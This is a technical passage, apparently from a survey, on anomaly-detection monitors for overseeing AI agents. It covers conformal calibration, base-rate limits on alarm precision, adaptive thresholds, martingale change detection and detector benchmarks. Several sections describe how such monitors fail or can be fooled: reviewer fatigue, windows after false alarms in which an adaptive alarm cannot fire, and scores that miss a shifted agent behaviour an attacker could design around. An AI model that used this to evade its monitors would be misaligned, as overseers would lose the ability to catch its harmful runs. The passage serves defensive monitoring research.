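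Fewer false alarms again mean fewer detections. Suppose the scores of normal steps are independent and follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and a bad step scores 3 higher on average. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms per step and catches 75% of bad steps. Getting 1% per run of 200 steps requires a threshold of 3.89, which catches only 19%. Long runs also have more chances to reach a high score, so they largely determine any threshold they share with short runs. Some robot monitors, such as the one in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), change the threshold during a run.

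Kumar and colleagues try to recover some detection by accumulating evidence. At each step, their monitor combines six signals into a score S_t. These include how unusual the screen is and how often the agent writes phrases such as "not working". The monitor then updates a running total:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5)

A single odd step has little effect, but a long series of slightly odd ones pushes the total over the threshold. The researchers calibrate this threshold on whole runs so that the false-alarm rate stays within the limit with 95% confidence. To check this, they randomly split the successful runs 200 times. The false-alarm rate on unseen runs exceeded the 10% limit in 4.5% of the splits. When the alarm caught a failure, it did so a median of 31 steps before the run ended.

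Overseers also need to know which event a guarantee covers. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a prediction set misses the truth at some step from the chance that the agent escalates at some step. Reviewers' workload depends on escalations, which a conformal guarantee for the prediction sets doesn't limit.

### When bad runs are rare

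Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad, and the alarm has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%. A million runs include 100 bad ones, and the alarm catches 90 of them. It also goes off for 9,999 of the 999,900 normal runs. So 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real, and perfect detection would raise that only to 1%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about computer security and concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the required rate may sometimes be too low to achieve.

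The table shows the effect of lowering the false-alarm rate, assuming that the scores of normal and bad runs are Gaussian with the same spread. The last column gives the fewest calibration runs with which the alarm can go off, since the smallest possible p-value with n calibration runs is 1/(n + 1).

| False-alarm rate | Bad runs caught | Share of alarms that are real | Minimum calibration runs |
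|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 6.5% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 46% | 31% | 9,999 |
| 0.001% | 26% | 72% | 99,999 |

An alarm with low precision can still be useful. At a 1% false alarm rate, the company with 2,000 runs a day gets 20 false alarms a day and a real one every five or six days. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, that is about five hours of work a day, which the company might think worthwhile to catch 90% of its bad runs. The company would read about 112 runs for each bad one it finds, compared with 10,000 if it chose runs at random.

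### Limiting the share of false alarms

An overseer can try to limit the share of alarms that are false, instead of fixing the share of normal runs that raise an alarm. The expected value of the share of alarms that are false is called the false discovery rate, and the usual method for controlling it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To keep the rate at 10% for a day's 2,000 runs, the overseer sorts their p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.10/2,000. The overseer then sends the k runs with the smallest p-values to the reviewers. The threshold becomes more lenient on days when many runs look strange.

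Conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set, so if its scores happen to be low, every new run looks stranger. Bates and colleagues prove that this makes the p-values positively dependent in a way that leaves the procedure valid. *GridAnchor* (2026) uses the procedure with conformal p-values to check the claims of AI agents that manage electricity grids. Some other ways of combining the p-values fail. Fisher's test, which adds up their logarithms to judge whether a batch contains any outlier, gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5% when the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set.

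The procedure is less helpful when bad runs are rare. To flag a single run out of 2,000, it needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less, which requires at least 19,999 calibration runs. With only 999, it could not flag any run unless at least 20 runs that day scored higher than every calibration run. It also can't be applied until the day's runs have finished, and by then the refund agent has already paid the refunds.

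The 10% false discovery rate can also mislead, because a day without alarms counts as a day with no false discoveries. With the same Gaussian scores as before, a threshold of 0.00005 catches 39% of bad runs. The company would then see about 0.08 real alarms and 0.1 false ones per day, so more than half of its alarms would be false even though the false discovery rate was about 10%. That is still far better than 99% false alarms, but the company catches fewer than half as many bad runs as before. Bates and colleagues also note that the guarantee is an average over calibration sets and may not hold for an overseer's particular set.

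Another way is to estimate the probability that each flagged case is a false alarm. Scott and Kolaczyk (2007), in *Nonparametric Assessment of Contamination in Multivariate Data*, do this with minimum-volume sets. They find the smallest such set that contains each observation, then estimate the share of data outside it that is anomalous. The estimate is πμ(Gᶜ)/Q(Gᶜ), where π is the overall share of anomalies, μ(Gᶜ) is the share of anomalies that fall outside the set G, and Q(Gᶜ) is the share of all data that does. They can estimate π and Q from the data. But precision, like the detection rate, depends on what the bad runs look like, so the user has to supply μ, the distribution of anomalies. In their examples, Scott and Kolaczyk take it to be uniform.

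### The people who read the alarms

All these calculations assume that reviewers recognize the bad runs that the detector flags. If reviewers dismiss half of the real alarms, a detector that flags 90% of bad runs leads to only 45% of them being stopped.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. The paper describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly confirm an agent's requests stop paying close attention, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. In one study it reviews, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies it cites found that long use of automation reduced people's vigilance and ability to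 recognize abnormalities.

Most of this evidence concerns approval requests and everyday use of AI tools, so it applies only indirectly to people who review anomaly alarms. But a reviewer who sees 111 harmless runs for every bad one is in a similar position, and is probably more likely to dismiss the bad one than if a third of the alarms were real. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognize fatigue. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends judging monitors by their operators' results, including successful interventions and missed failures. A company could do this by occasionally adding a known bad run to the reviewers' queue and recording whether they notice it.

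### When the agent changes

Calibration depends on the first of the five premises, a stable baseline distribution, because a new run must be exchangeable with the calibration runs. A change in the model, the tools or the customers' requests breaks exchangeability.

Kumar and colleagues tested one such change by replacing the model that writes their agent's plans with a stronger one and leaving the monitor as it was. The false-alarm rate tripled. The scores still separated failures from successes to some extent, with a 72% chance that a random failure scored higher than a random success, but the old threshold was now too low. They conclude that every such change requires recalibration on successful runs of the new system. The company with 200 agents would need half a day to collect 999 runs, plus time to check them. A shop with 50 requests a day would need 20 days, and its false-alarm rate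 would not be guaranteed during that time.

Gradual change is harder to deal with because there is no obvious time to recalibrate. Recalibrating every month on recent runs keeps the false-alarm rate steady, but if the agent gets slightly more careless each month, the overseer will come to treat that carelessness as normal. The overseer also has to put false alarms back into the calibration set after review, because leaving them out would remove the highest scores and lower the threshold with each recalibration.

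An agent's own actions can also shift the distribution of what it encounters next, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes. The paper lists conformal guarantees without exchangeability among the field's open problems. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines a related failure, in which the monitored learner produces the scores that the monitor uses.

### A threshold that follows the errors

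Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeability and correct the threshold after every case. For an alarm, let a be the desired false-alarm rate and a_t the rate at which the overseer currently sets the threshold. After each normal run, the overseer updates it:

a_{t+1} = a_t + η(a − e_t)

Here e_t is 1 if the run raised a false alarm and 0 if it didn't, and η is a small step size. Each false alarm shifts the threshold so that the next alarm is harder to trigger, and each run without one makes it slightly easier.

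Gibbs and Candès prove that after T runs, the share of false alarms differs from a by at most (max{a₁, 1 − a₁} + η)/(Tη), whatever the data are. This holds because a_t always stays between −η and 1 + η, since the method raises no alarms when a_t is below 0 and always raises one when it is above 1. As a_t is a running total of the deviations from the target, the sum of those deviations is also bounded. They tested the method on stock market volatility, where a fixed threshold failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one kept its error rate near the target.

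With a = 1% and η = 0.005, the step size they used for a 10% target, the bound is about 199/T. It allows a deviation of ten percentage points after the company's first day and 0.2 points after 50 days. The method also needs feedback on every error. An overseer who reviews every alarm learns which were false, so this requirement is easier to meet here than in many other applications. But if tired reviewers mark real problems as false alarms, the method stops raising alarms about those problems.

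The long-run average can also be correct even when there are long periods without any protection. Starting from 1%, three false alarms in a row reduce a_t to −0.00485. Each quiet run adds 0.00005, so the alarm can't go off during roughly the next 97 runs, whatever the agent does. A smaller step size avoids this but makes the threshold slower to adjust after a real change.

### Betting that nothing has changed

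An overseer may prefer to detect a change rather than adapt to it automatically. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) distinguishes screening for unusual cases from monitoring whether the whole stream of cases has changed, and recommends conformal test martingales for monitoring. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) use these martingales in *Retrain or not retrain* to decide when a prediction system needs retraining.

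If runs are exchangeable, their conformal p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, provided that each new run joins the comparison set and ties are broken at random. The overseer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against this. One bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p after each run, where p is that run's p-value, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are uniform, the average factor is 1, so the overseer can't expect to gain. If a model update makes runs stranger, with p-values around 0.1, the money exceeds 100 after about 14 runs.

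By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches c is at most 1/c, as long as nothing changes. An overseer who raises an alarm when the money reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

Vovk and colleagues tried the method on a dataset of wines that switched from white to red. With the refund manager's score, the distance to the nearest training example, the alarm came after a median of 29 red wines. With one of the other scores, it took 720. The money also shrinks while nothing changes, so a late change can take a long time to show. Two older procedures solve this problem. CUSUM measures the gain since the most favorable starting point, and Shiryaev–Roberts sums the gains over all starting points. The guarantee then applies to the average wait for a false alarm, which would be at least 50 days for the company with a threshold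 of 100,000.

Kumar and colleagues also ran a martingale within each run of their computer-use agent, betting on the p-values of its steps. With the limit set at 10%, it raised false alarms in 9.7% of successful runs. It detected fewer failures than their main alarm but detected them earlier. Ville's inequality guarantees the limit only if each bet is fair given the previous steps. This is questionable because each step of a run depends so much on the last, so the measured 9.7% is stronger evidence than the theorem that the limit holds for this agent.

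A martingale can miss a very large change. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives an example with two correlated Gaussian variables, X and Y, and a score based on how probable Y is given X. When both means moved from 0 to 2, the money grew to more than 10²⁵⁵. When they moved to 20 and 10, a much larger change, the p-values stayed uniform and the money shrank. The score measured only the relation between X and Y, which the second change preserved.

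The refund agent could change in the same way. Suppose the manager's score measures only how well the refund fits the number of tool calls. If the agent began making twelve calls and paying $400 on every request, each refund would fit its number of calls, and no bet on the p-values could be expected to make money. Adding a score for the distance from the usual number of calls and the usual refund would expose this change, as a similar addition did in Hallberg Szabadváry's example. The combined score might still miss other changes, and Hallberg Szabadváry warns that an attacker who knows the score and the normal distribution may be able to design one that it misses.

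## One-class detection in high dimensions

Calibration sets the false-alarm rate for any anomaly score, but how many bad runs the alarm catches depends on the score. Most current scores work on long lists of numbers, such as text embeddings, and data with that many dimensions have an unfamiliar geometry.

### Where the samples lie

Suppose normal behavior follows a standard Gaussian distribution in 384 dimensions, the size of a small text embedding. A sample's squared distance from the center is the sum of 384 squared Gaussian numbers, so it has a mean of 384 and a standard deviation of about 28. The distance itself is therefore usually close to √384, or 19.6, and about 99% of samples are between 17.7 and 21.4 from the center. The chance that a sample is within 10 of the center is below 10⁻⁵⁰.

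Yet the density is highest at the center, about 10⁸³ times as high as at a distance of 19.6. The 99% minimum-volume set is a ball of radius 21.2 that includes the center, although no sample will fall there. The part of the ball within 17.7 of the center makes up less than 10⁻³⁰ of its volume, so removing it would barely make the set smaller.

Information theorists call the shell that the samples occupy a typical set. It contains the points at which −log p(x) is within some ε of its average value, the entropy H:

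|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For this Gaussian, the condition is ½|r² − 384| ≤ ε, where r is the distance from the center. Setting ε = 36 gives the shell from 17.7 to 21.4. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed testing whether data belong to the typical set instead of whether their density is high. They note that the typical set is not the smallest set with high probability, though its size is of the same order.

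If anomalies are evenly spread, an alarm can use either the ball or the shell, because their volumes are nearly equal. The choice matters for anomalies that cluster more tightly around the center than normal behavior does. In two dimensions, an alarm that fired outside the disc caught almost no anomalies that were half as spread out as normal behavior, and even the best alarm caught only 19%. In 384 dimensions, such anomalies lie about 9.8 from the center. An alarm that fires outside the ball still catches almost none of them, but one that fires outside the shell catches almost all.

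Using the shell moves the outer limit only from 21.2 to 21.4, which makes the check for low densities slightly less strict. So in hundreds of dimensions, an overseer should usually flag very high densities as well as very low ones. Most real requests are odd in some respect, so a run that is close to average in all 384 respects is suspicious. The agent may be sending every customer the same stock reply.

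### How distances concentrate

Distances between samples also become nearly equal. Two independent samples from this Gaussian are about √768, or 27.7, apart. If the log holds 5,000 runs, the nearest to a new normal run is about 24.5 away and the farthest about 31. In two dimensions, the farthest would typically be more than 100 times as far as the nearest.

Distance can still be useful for detecting anomalies, depending on how many features they change. Suppose an anomaly shifts each of the 384 features by half a standard deviation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an alarm on any one feature catches 2% of such anomalies, while an alarm on the distance from the center catches 80%, because the small shifts add up. If an anomaly instead shifts one feature by five standard deviations and leaves the rest alone, an alarm on that feature catches 99%, and the alarm on distance catches only 8%. The shift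 adds 25 to the squared distance, which already has a standard deviation of about 28 from run to run.

Measuring many features makes it easier to detect anomalies that change many of them slightly, but harder to detect anomalies that change one of them a lot. A refund that is ordinary except that the money goes to the wrong account is probably of the second kind.

### Foreign images with high likelihood

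A neural network can learn a density from examples, and inputs with low density can then be flagged as anomalies. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this method can fail badly. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood (the density the model assigns) of photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection.

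They expressed likelihood as the number of bits needed to encode each of an image's 3,072 numbers, so fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs took 3.46 bits and house numbers took 2.39. Over a whole image the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, even though the model had been trained on CIFAR-10. Two other types of model failed in the same way. Averaging five copies of Glow did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped, because the house numbers had higher densities throughout. The reverse test worked, as a model trained on house numbers did not give the CIFAR-10 photographs higher densities.

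Researchers have proposed several explanations. Nalisnick and colleagues pointed to the spread of pixel values. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the normal data, like the Gaussian anomalies with half the normal spread. Images of a single color scored even higher, and the researchers could raise the likelihood of any collection by making its images grayer.

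*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, gives a more general account based on entropy. If P is the normal distribution of the data, Q the foreign one and p the model's density, then

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second distribution describes the first. Even with a perfect model, for which KL(P‖p) is zero, the left side can be negative if the foreign data have much lower entropy, meaning they are simpler. For the Gaussian anomalies with half the spread, KL(Q‖p) is 122 and the difference in entropy is −266, so the anomalies' log density is on average 144 higher than the normal data's. In two dimensions, the gap is only 0.75.

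The typicality explanation is closely related. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers high density but never generates anything like them, just as a high-dimensional Gaussian is densest at its center but never produces a sample there. Nalisnick and colleagues tested for typicality by comparing the average log density of a small batch of images with the average on the training data. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten.

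But the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs. Results also depended on the model. With models trained on pictures of clothing, the test flagged every batch of 25 pictures of letters using Glow but only 1% of batches using PixelCNN, because PixelCNN gave letters and clothing almost the same range of densities. An overseer could use such a test to check runs ten at a time, but it may be too weak to stop a single bad refund.

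Others blame the models. Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) argued that flows learn how neighboring pixels relate instead of what the picture shows, and Zhang and colleagues (2021) attributed the failure to errors in the estimated density. The entropy formula shows that the failure can happen even with a perfect model. But Glow and PixelCNN give different results on the same images, so the model matters too.

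Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the role of entropy directly by adding a little random noise to the house numbers, which made them more complex. A flow that had assigned them higher likelihoods than the photographs then separated the two almost perfectly. An overseer doesn't know which inputs are foreign, so Kim and Yoon's practical method adds more noise to images that are less similar to the normal ones in a pretrained network's representation. The method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, without the image. In that version, all the information about the image comes from the similarity measure, so the density model seems to add little to a nearest-neighbor comparison in the same representation.

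Other remedies divide the likelihood by a second model's likelihood or correct it for the image's complexity. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that these remedies still base each decision on one or a few numbers from the model.

Recent work suggests that the failure occurs mostly with raw pixels. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features. Anomalies had a higher density than normal cases more than half the time on only one dataset, where most other methods failed too. No other method beat the flow by a wide margin on any of the 47. The plain test for low density also did better overall than the typicality test, so the two-sided alarm may not be worth using when there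 are few features.

Researchers tested the effect of dimension by reducing images to fewer components. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal case (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With a flow trained on CIFAR-100 and house numbers as anomalies, the AUROC was 0.08 with 1,024 components and 0.35 with 30. With the roles reversed, it was 0.99 with 1,024 components and 0.86 with 30. Using more components moved the AUROC further from chance in both cases, down in the first and up in the second.

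Learned representations sometimes help. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, estimated densities from an image classifier's features instead of from pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC was 0.87 for outside images that were similar to it and 0.92 for very different ones, close to the best existing detectors. With the more varied ImageNet-200, the AUROC was 0.52 and 0.64, worse than the 0.71 and 0.77 from fitting a single Gaussian. They suspect that their diffusion model was too small or undertrained for 200 kinds of image.

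### How the main detectors work

The nearest-neighbor detector scores a new run by its distance to the k-th nearest logged run, which reflects how dense the log is at that point. The estimated density is inversely proportional to the volume of the ball centered on the new run that reaches this neighbor, so in 384 dimensions a 1% longer distance means an estimated density about 46 times lower. The local outlier factor, a variant, compares this density with the densities around the neighbors, so that a run in a naturally sparse area doesn't look anomalous just because its neighbors are far away.

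An isolation forest finds anomalies by building many random trees, without computing distances. For each tree, it takes a small random sample of the log, picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value of that feature, and repeats this on each part until every point is alone. It then averages the number of cuts needed to isolate each point, which is lower for anomalies. If 255 points have values between 0 and 1 and one has the value 10, the first cut on that feature isolates the odd point about 90% of the time, while an ordinary point needs about ten cuts. With 384 features, however, ten random cuts have less than a 3% chance of including any particular feature, so a point that is anomalous in only one feature gets nearly the same average as an ordinary point.

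An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each run, and its reconstruction error in effect measures the run's distance from the surface on which normal runs lie. For the refund agent, a linear autoencoder that compresses each run to a single number would learn the line from $20 after four calls to $400 after twelve. A $400 refund after two calls is far from the line, so its error is large. A $5,530 refund after 120 calls is exactly on the line, so its error is zero even though the log contains nothing like it. A more flexible network can avoid this mistake but may learn to reconstruct anomalies too.

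Deep SVDD (support vector data description) trains a neural network φ to map normal runs close to a fixed point c. It chooses the network's weights W to

minimize (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖²

The score of a new run is the squared distance from c to its mapped point. Another version also learns the radius R of a ball around c. It replaces the average distance with R² + (1/νn) Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²). Minimizing this keeps the ball small but allows some runs to fall outside it, much as the one-class support vector machine does.

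The data term doesn't prevent the network from ignoring its input. If the network outputs c for every run, all the distances are zero, and so are all the anomaly scores. Ruff and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2018, rule out the obvious ways this can happen. They choose a c that differs from the network's output when all its weights are zero, remove the constant terms from its layers, and avoid activation functions that level off at a fixed value.

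The network can still partially collapse by ignoring a feature that hardly varies in the log, and it would then miss a sudden change in that feature. The size of the ball is also a poor measure of how tightly the method encloses normal behavior, because the network can shrink the whole space in which the ball lies.

### What an AUROC means at a 1% false-alarm rate

Most benchmarks report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. An overseer with few reviewers uses only the far left of the curve, where the false-alarm rate is low. The table shows the detection rate there if the scores of normal and bad runs are Gaussian with the same spread.

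| AUROC | Bad runs caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 13% |
| 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 83% |
| 0.995 | 91% |

An AUROC of 0.90, which many papers present as a good result, would mean missing 70% of bad runs. The true figure can be much higher or lower, because the AUROC averages over all thresholds. If 80% of bad runs score higher than every normal run and the rest score just like normal runs, the AUROC is 0.90 and the alarm catches 80% of bad runs. If bad runs instead have the same scores as the highest-scoring fifth of normal runs, the AUROC is still 0.90, but the alarm catches 5% of bad runs.

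Some papers also report the false-alarm rate at which a detector catches 95% of anomalies. In the comparison by Järve and colleagues, the nearest-neighbor detector had an AUROC of 0.91 at separating CIFAR-10 images from similar foreign images, but at the threshold that caught 95% of the foreign images, it also flagged 34% of the normal ones. At that rate, the company with 2,000 runs a day would have to review about 680 normal runs each day.

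Calculating an AUROC requires labeled anomalies. Clémençon and Thomas propose a substitute, the Mass Volume curve, that needs only normal data. For each fraction α, the curve gives the volume of the region containing the fraction α of normal data that the detector scores as most normal. A lower curve is better, and scoring by the true density gives the lowest. In effect, it is a receiver operating characteristic curve with evenly spread points in place of real anomalies.

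In high dimensions, evenly spread points are too easy a test for a detector. If they are spread across a 384-dimensional cube that extends four standard deviations either side of the center, only about one in 10⁹⁸ falls inside the minimum-volume ball for the Gaussian example. Almost any detector would flag them all, and the overseer couldn't estimate the ball's volume by drawing random points from the cube.

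### How the detectors compare

ADBench (Han et al., 2022) compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets. None of its 14 unsupervised methods, which learn without labels, was statistically better than the others. Kim et al. (2026) ran 14 methods on ADBench's 47 tabular datasets, training each method on half of the normal data and testing it on the other half plus all the anomalies. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) combined ten detectors with 33 embeddings on 12 text datasets. The embeddings had 300 to 4,096 dimensions, and the training sets contained 3,000 to about 29,000 normal texts.

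The table gives average AUROCs for the detectors discussed here. The last column uses each detector's best-performing embedding on each dataset.

| Detector | Tabular data (Kim and colleagues) | Text, average embedding (Xiao and Fan) | Text, best embedding (Xiao and Fan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 0.86 | not tested | not tested |
| Nearest neighbor | not tested | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
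| Autoencoder | not tested | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Isolation forest | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Detectors' rankings on one kind of data carry over poorly to another. The flow led on tables and was among the top two methods on 40% of them. On text, nearest neighbors led with the best embedding, and the autoencoder led narrowly with the average one. The one-class support vector machine was near the bottom on tables but second on text with the best embedding. The isolation forest fell from a respectable place on tables to last on text, as one would expect of a method that cuts one random feature at a time when there are thousands. Xiao and Fan found no advantage for deep detectors over simple ones on embeddings from a language model.

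The choice of embedding often matters more than the choice of detector. On text messages with spam as the anomalies, the nearest-neighbor detector had an AUROC of 0.33 with embeddings from BERT, an older language model, and 0.95 with the best embedding. A value of 0.33 means that spam was usually closer to the logged legitimate messages than new legitimate messages were. So anomalies can look more normal than normal data even when the inputs aren't raw pixels and the detector doesn't calculate a likelihood.

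Results also vary greatly between datasets. The nearest-neighbor detector averaged 0.95 across embeddings at recognizing Wikipedia entries from the wrong category, but 0.56 at telling abstracts in other fields from psychology abstracts. Kim and colleagues also tested the flow on ten sets of image and text embeddings, and it outperformed all six competing deep methods on nine of them. Its AUROC ranged from 0.95 on CIFAR-10 to 0.50 on movie reviews, which is no better than chance.

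In Xiao and Fan's movie-review datasets, positive reviews are normal and negative ones are anomalies. Both kinds of review use similar words about similar films, so their embeddings lie close together. Xiao and Fan also showed language models 100 normal texts and asked them to rate new ones. On short movie reviews, this gave an AUROC of 0.82 with Mistral-7B, compared with 0.56 for an autoencoder on embeddings from the same model family. Over all 12 datasets, however, the autoencoder averaged 0.81 and the prompted model 0.56. Mistral-7B is small and dates from 2023, so a current model might do much better.

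These numbers are probably higher than an overseer with no examples of anomalous behavior would achieve. Choosing the best embedding for each dataset requires the labeled anomalies in the test set. Kim and colleagues used one group of settings per method for all the tables, but they chose it to maximize the average AUROC on those same tables, which also requires labeled anomalies.

### What a few labeled anomalies add

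Han and colleagues found that most methods given labels for 1% of the anomalies outperformed the best unsupervised method. The comparison is a little unfair to one-class training, because their unsupervised methods learned from data that still contained anomalies, whereas an overseer can check the log for anomalies before training on it. Even so, there is good reason to expect a large gain from labeling a few anomalies.

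The distance alarm caught 8% of the anomalies discussed earlier, which shift one of 384 features by five standard deviations. If the overseer has ten labeled examples that shift the same feature, their average shows a shift of about 5 in that feature and random errors of about 0.3 in each of the others. Scoring new runs by how far they lie in the direction of this average catches about 79% of such anomalies at the same false-alarm rate. But if the next problem affects a different feature, this score catches hardly more than 1%, the same as choosing runs at random. An overseer with a few examples should therefore keep the one-class alarm and add a second one for the known kind of problem, dividing the permitted false alarms between them.

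Labeled examples also help in choosing a detector. Škvára and colleagues (2018) compared two types of deep generative model with nearest neighbors and found that the generative models performed better only when known anomalies were available for choosing their settings.

### Whether practice escapes the slow rates

In the best of these results, detectors with 10,000 or 20,000 examples have AUROCs above 0.95, even though in theory 10,000 examples should be far too few to estimate a normal region of unknown shape in hundreds of dimensions. They succeed because the benchmark problems are easier than the one the theory addresses. The theoretical rates describe how precisely an estimate locates the region's boundary, but a Wikipedia entry from the wrong category may lie so far outside the region that a very rough boundary is enough to catch it.

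Several findings suggest that detection often doesn't require an accurate density. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows can be enough when the detector uses scores from their individual layers. Kim and colleagues found that a simple flow did better overall than a more expressive one, and a single Gaussian beat the diffusion model of Järve and colleagues on ImageNet-200. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) had already recommended comparing deep models with a Gaussian as a safeguard. On CIFAR-10, however, the diffusion model detected similar foreign images far better than the Gaussian (AUROC 0.87 versus 0.69), so a better density estimate sometimes helps.

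The representation explains much of the success, but probably not by reducing the dimension enough to make the region easy to estimate. Kim and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the CIFAR-10 embeddings at 23 and of the SVHN embeddings at 18. Halving the symmetric difference would then take about 34 million times as much data for CIFAR-10 and 1 million times as much for SVHN. Yet the flow's AUROC was 0.95 on the CIFAR-10 embeddings and only 0.58 on the SVHN embeddings, even though the SVHN embeddings have the lower dimension. Raw pixels have even lower estimated intrinsic dimensions, about 11 for CIFAR-10 and 7 for SVHN, but likelihood fails worst on them.

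A good representation seems to put anomalies far from the normal data. This weakens the third premise, because an overseer may not need an accurate estimate of the normal region if trouble lies well outside it. But the overseer then depends on the representation to separate trouble from normal work, and it can't check this using only logs of normal work. An embedding of movie reviews, for example, may represent their subject very well and still put praise and complaints side by side.

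## Whether behavior that needs oversight is unusual

An overseer can check the first four premises at least partly against logs, because they concern normal behavior, but the fifth concerns behavior that isn't in those logs. Let Q be the probability distribution of behavior that needs oversight, and let G be the normal region. The alarm misses any behavior from Q that falls inside G, so its detection rate is 1 − Q(G).

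Suppose G contains 99% of normal behavior. The detection rate is 100% if every bad run falls outside G, 1% if bad runs have the same distribution as normal ones, and zero if they all fall inside G. Logging more normal runs improves the estimate of G but can't show which case holds, because that depends on Q(G), the share of bad runs that fall inside G.

### Density and the odds of trouble

Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem, out-of-distribution detection, which means recognizing inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual detectors don't address what their users want to know, which is how likely an input x is to come from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the likelihood ratio from Neyman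 and Pearson's result, which here is the density of out-of-distribution inputs at x divided by the density of normal inputs at x. A model of normal data provides only the second density.

In their simplest example, normal values follow a standard Gaussian distribution and foreign values follow a Gaussian with a mean of 2. The detector models normal values as a Gaussian whose mean the user can set. A mean of 0 describes normal values perfectly, but detection is best as the mean goes to minus infinity. With the correct model and a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector flags values below −2.58 or above 2.58 and catches 28% of foreign values. With an extremely low mean and the same false-alarm rate, it flags only values above 2.33 and catches 37%. If the foreign values had been centered on −2, the model with the extremely low mean would have caught almost none of them.

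Li and colleagues found something similar with real images. They fitted Gaussians to the internal features of an image classifier, then made the fit worse in steps. Detection of foreign images improved at every step.

They also measured how much worse detection is when the most useful features aren't known. Keeping only those features raised the AUROC of a distance-based detector by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing them required examples of the foreign images, and features chosen for one foreign collection made detection worse on others. In some cases the network hadn't learned the useful features. Training a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart does little to teach it how cats differ from dogs, and a detector using that network's features separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.54.

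Most of these experiments use image classifiers, and an overseer can choose a richer representation. Li and colleagues report that pretraining on many classes generally helps. But the argument from Bayes' rule applies to any representation.

### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any algorithm can learn to detect foreign data from normal examples alone. They extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which treats one-class detection as a special case. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough normal data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error for every combination of normal and foreign distributions under consideration.

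If every combination is possible, no algorithm can do this, because normal and foreign data may overlap. Suppose normal refund requests are spread evenly over ten price bands, half of all requests are fraudulent, and all the frauds fall in one band. An alarm on that band alone wrongly flags a tenth of the normal requests, so its error rate is 5% of all requests. A manager who doesn't know the band can set the alarm on all ten, but this wrongly flags every normal request and raises the error rate to 50%. If the manager leaves any band out, the frauds may all be in it, and the error rate is again at least 50%. Logs of normal requests don't help, since they look the same whichever band the frauds are in.

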